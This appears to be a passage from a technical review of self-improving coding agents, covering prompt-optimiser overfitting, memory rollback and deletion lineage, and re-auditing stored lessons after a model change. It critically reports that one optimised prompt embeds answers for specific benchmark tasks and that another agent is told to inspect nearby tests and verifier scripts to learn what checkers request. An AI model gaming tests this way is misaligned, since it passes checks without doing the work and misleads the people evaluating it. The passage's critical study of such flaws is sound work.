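Wang and colleagues emphasise that GEPA's agent fell below the unoptimised one when the new tasks were added, but only by one trial. The 44 trials seem to include the first 24. If so, GEPA's agent passed 7 of the 20 trials on new tasks and the unoptimised agent passed 10, a gap that could easily be due to chance. By the same calculation, Meta Harness passed 14, one more than RELAI-VCL.

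Reading GEPA's prompt gives much better evidence that it had overfitted. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first round and 195 after the second. The 103-line version has lessons for three named tasks. For a web server setup task, it gives the likely path of the file that the test requests. The second round added lessons for two more tasks, including the exact text that a test looks for in the output. A reviewer could have spotted these answers before anyone ran the agent on a new task.

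RELAI-VCL, the winning agent, has changes that name no tasks, and Wang and colleagues describe them as general. But one instruction tells the agent to inspect any nearby tests or verifier scripts to find out what a checker will request, and a later change extends the search for such files to more folders. This may help on most benchmark tasks but be of little use in ordinary work, where there is often no test to find.

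Meta Harness had the opposite problem in the second round. Every change it proposed scored worse than its existing agent, but it adopted one anyway, and its successes fell from 30 to 26. Keeping the existing agent would have avoided the loss.

The comparison doesn't show how much the no-regression rule contributed, because the optimisers also differed in what they could edit, and the study didn't test RELAI-VCL without the rule. All three authors work at RELAI.ai, which makes RELAI-VCL. They present the result as specific to this test, not as a general law.

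The rule is still sensible, though a strict version needs repeated runs. An agent that passes each of 15 old tasks 95% of the time would pass all 15 in a single round only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵), even with no change, so the strict version would reject more than half of all harmless changes. A developer can allow a small loss, as the falsification gate does, or repeat any old task that seems to have got worse.

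### Rollback and deletion

If an auditor can't find the faulty item, the team can roll the whole store back to an earlier date. This is quick if the harness has kept dated copies, but it discards every good lesson stored since then. The team can recover some of these by putting them through the admission gate again. The rollback has to include summaries and search indexes as well as notes, or the agent may still receive a copy of the fault. A rollback doesn't undo the agent's past actions, such as installing packages or paying refunds.

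Keeping old versions is the wrong policy when an item contains private information that someone has asked the team to delete. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant a new door code and later asks it to forget the message. By then the door code may also be in a stored fact, a daily summary, a user profile, a search index and a backup. The database may also keep the deleted text in unused disk space. Ameur and colleagues read the source code of mem0, an open-source memory system, and found that deleting a memory writes its old text into a history table.

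Researchers planted secrets in conversations and tested whether someone with all the files and the current encryption keys could recover the secrets after deletion. Of 71 secrets, 70 were still recoverable after ordinary deletion. Giving each item its own key and destroying that key when the item was deleted barely helped, because 67 secrets survived in text that a model had derived from the original messages.

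The paper's own system, Linera, encrypts each derived item with a key computed from the keys of everything the model received when it wrote that item. Destroying a message's key therefore makes everything derived from that message unreadable, including copies in backups, without anyone having to find those items first. With Linera, none of the 71 secrets could be recovered.

The price is that Linera also destroys many harmless items. If users delete a random share p of their messages, an item written from f messages survives with a probability of about

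(1 − p)^f

If 1% of messages are deleted and each stored item was written from four messages, the expected loss is 3.9% of items. In the tests, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 3.8% of the items written from four messages at a time, but 73.0% of those written from whole sessions, which drew on far more messages. Developers who expect deletion requests should therefore have the model write each item from only a few messages.

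*Agentic Unlearning* (2026) uses a less drastic method for derived items. It counts the sources behind each item, and after a deletion it lowers the count or marks the item as outdated. This preserves more of the store, but an item's text may still contain what the user wanted removed. Marking an item may be enough when a source was merely wrong, provided the harness stops supplying the item until someone has revised it, but it isn't enough when the item contains a secret such as a door code.

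*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) found that deleting a stored record had no effect on an agent already running, because copies of the content remained in its answer, summary, plan and cache. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deletion to include removing every later message derived from the deleted content, because the content could otherwise reappear. The simplest remedy for the coding agent is to end any open session after a correction and start a new one.

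### What an edit can't reach

Ameur and colleagues list three things that no method of deleting stored memories can remove: what the model's weights already contain, information that also appears in other sources, and copies that left the system before the deletion request. If the user mentioned the door code in a second message, deleting the first message doesn't remove the code. Deleting the coding agent's note also doesn't remove a version that another developer's agent has saved on a different laptop. Even within one product, users may have to delete copies separately. *Always-On Agents* points out that ChatGPT has separate deletion steps for saved memories, past chats, files and data in connected apps.

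The weights are the hardest of these to deal with. In the worked example, the agent went back to installing the newest release once both items were gone. That tendency is in the weights, so editing the store can't remove it. The team can counteract it with an instruction or block it with a hook. *Agentic Unlearning* combines deletion from memory with changes to the weights, but a team that uses a model through a remote interface usually can't change the weights.

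Text derived from a faulty lesson can be a problem even if the harness has kept good records. Suppose the agent used the lesson "Prefer older versions of numerical packages" in ten later tasks, then wrote new lessons about those tasks. Because the agent was using old packages, one of the new lessons might describe a slow workaround for a feature that version 2 provides, without mentioning versions at all. Correcting the original lesson doesn't correct the workaround. Linera's rule for recording lineage would link the two, because it counts everything in the model's input as a source, whether or not the model used it. A record that lists only the sources a model cites could easily omit the connection.

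### Re-auditing after a change of model

When a team replaces the model, the stored text stays the same, but the tendencies it was written to correct may change. Earlier results about how the text affects behaviour then no longer hold. The most direct evidence comes from tests that gave the same text to different models. The effects of the optimised chess prompts, the exam-scheduling skills and the forty sets of misleading memories each varied greatly between models.

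Yin and colleagues' comparison of memory systems points the same way. The table shows the percentage of household tasks completed.

| Memory system | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 61.2 |
| SimpleMem | 32.8 | 92.5 |
| MemP | 56.7 | 57.7 |

SimpleMem hurt the older model and greatly helped the newer one, while MemP helped the older model and slightly hurt the newer one. This evidence is less direct because the stored text probably also differed between the two models.

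Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, call the more general problem "audit debt". A gate tests an item once, and every later use relies on that test even if conditions have changed. They found no memory store in their survey that rechecks each entry for the conditions in which an agent reuses it. Huang and Huang's proposal would make such checks easier, because it saves the original tests so that a team can repeat them on a new model.

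The falsification gate does some checking after it has stored a lesson. Each time the agent uses the lesson, the harness updates a running score,

u_new = ρu_old + (1 − ρ)V

where V is 1 if the lesson failed to have its expected effect or the task score was too low, and 0 otherwise. The constant ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old results fade. If u rises above a limit, the harness stops retrieving the lesson but keeps it in the archive. After a change of model, this would eventually catch a lesson that had become harmful, but only after it had caused several failures.

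When the model changes, an auditor has to repeat only some of the tests. Checks that a lesson follows from its source episodes still hold, as do a script's unit test results, because neither depends on which model will use the lesson or script. The auditor has to rerun tests of whether a lesson changes behaviour, whether the full memory makes the agent unsafe, and whether old tasks still work. If the embedding model has changed too, the auditor also has to rerun the search tests.

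Some of the new runs should use an empty store. The new model may read the lock file without any instruction, and a forgotten line about version 1 could then cause a mistake that the model wouldn't otherwise make.
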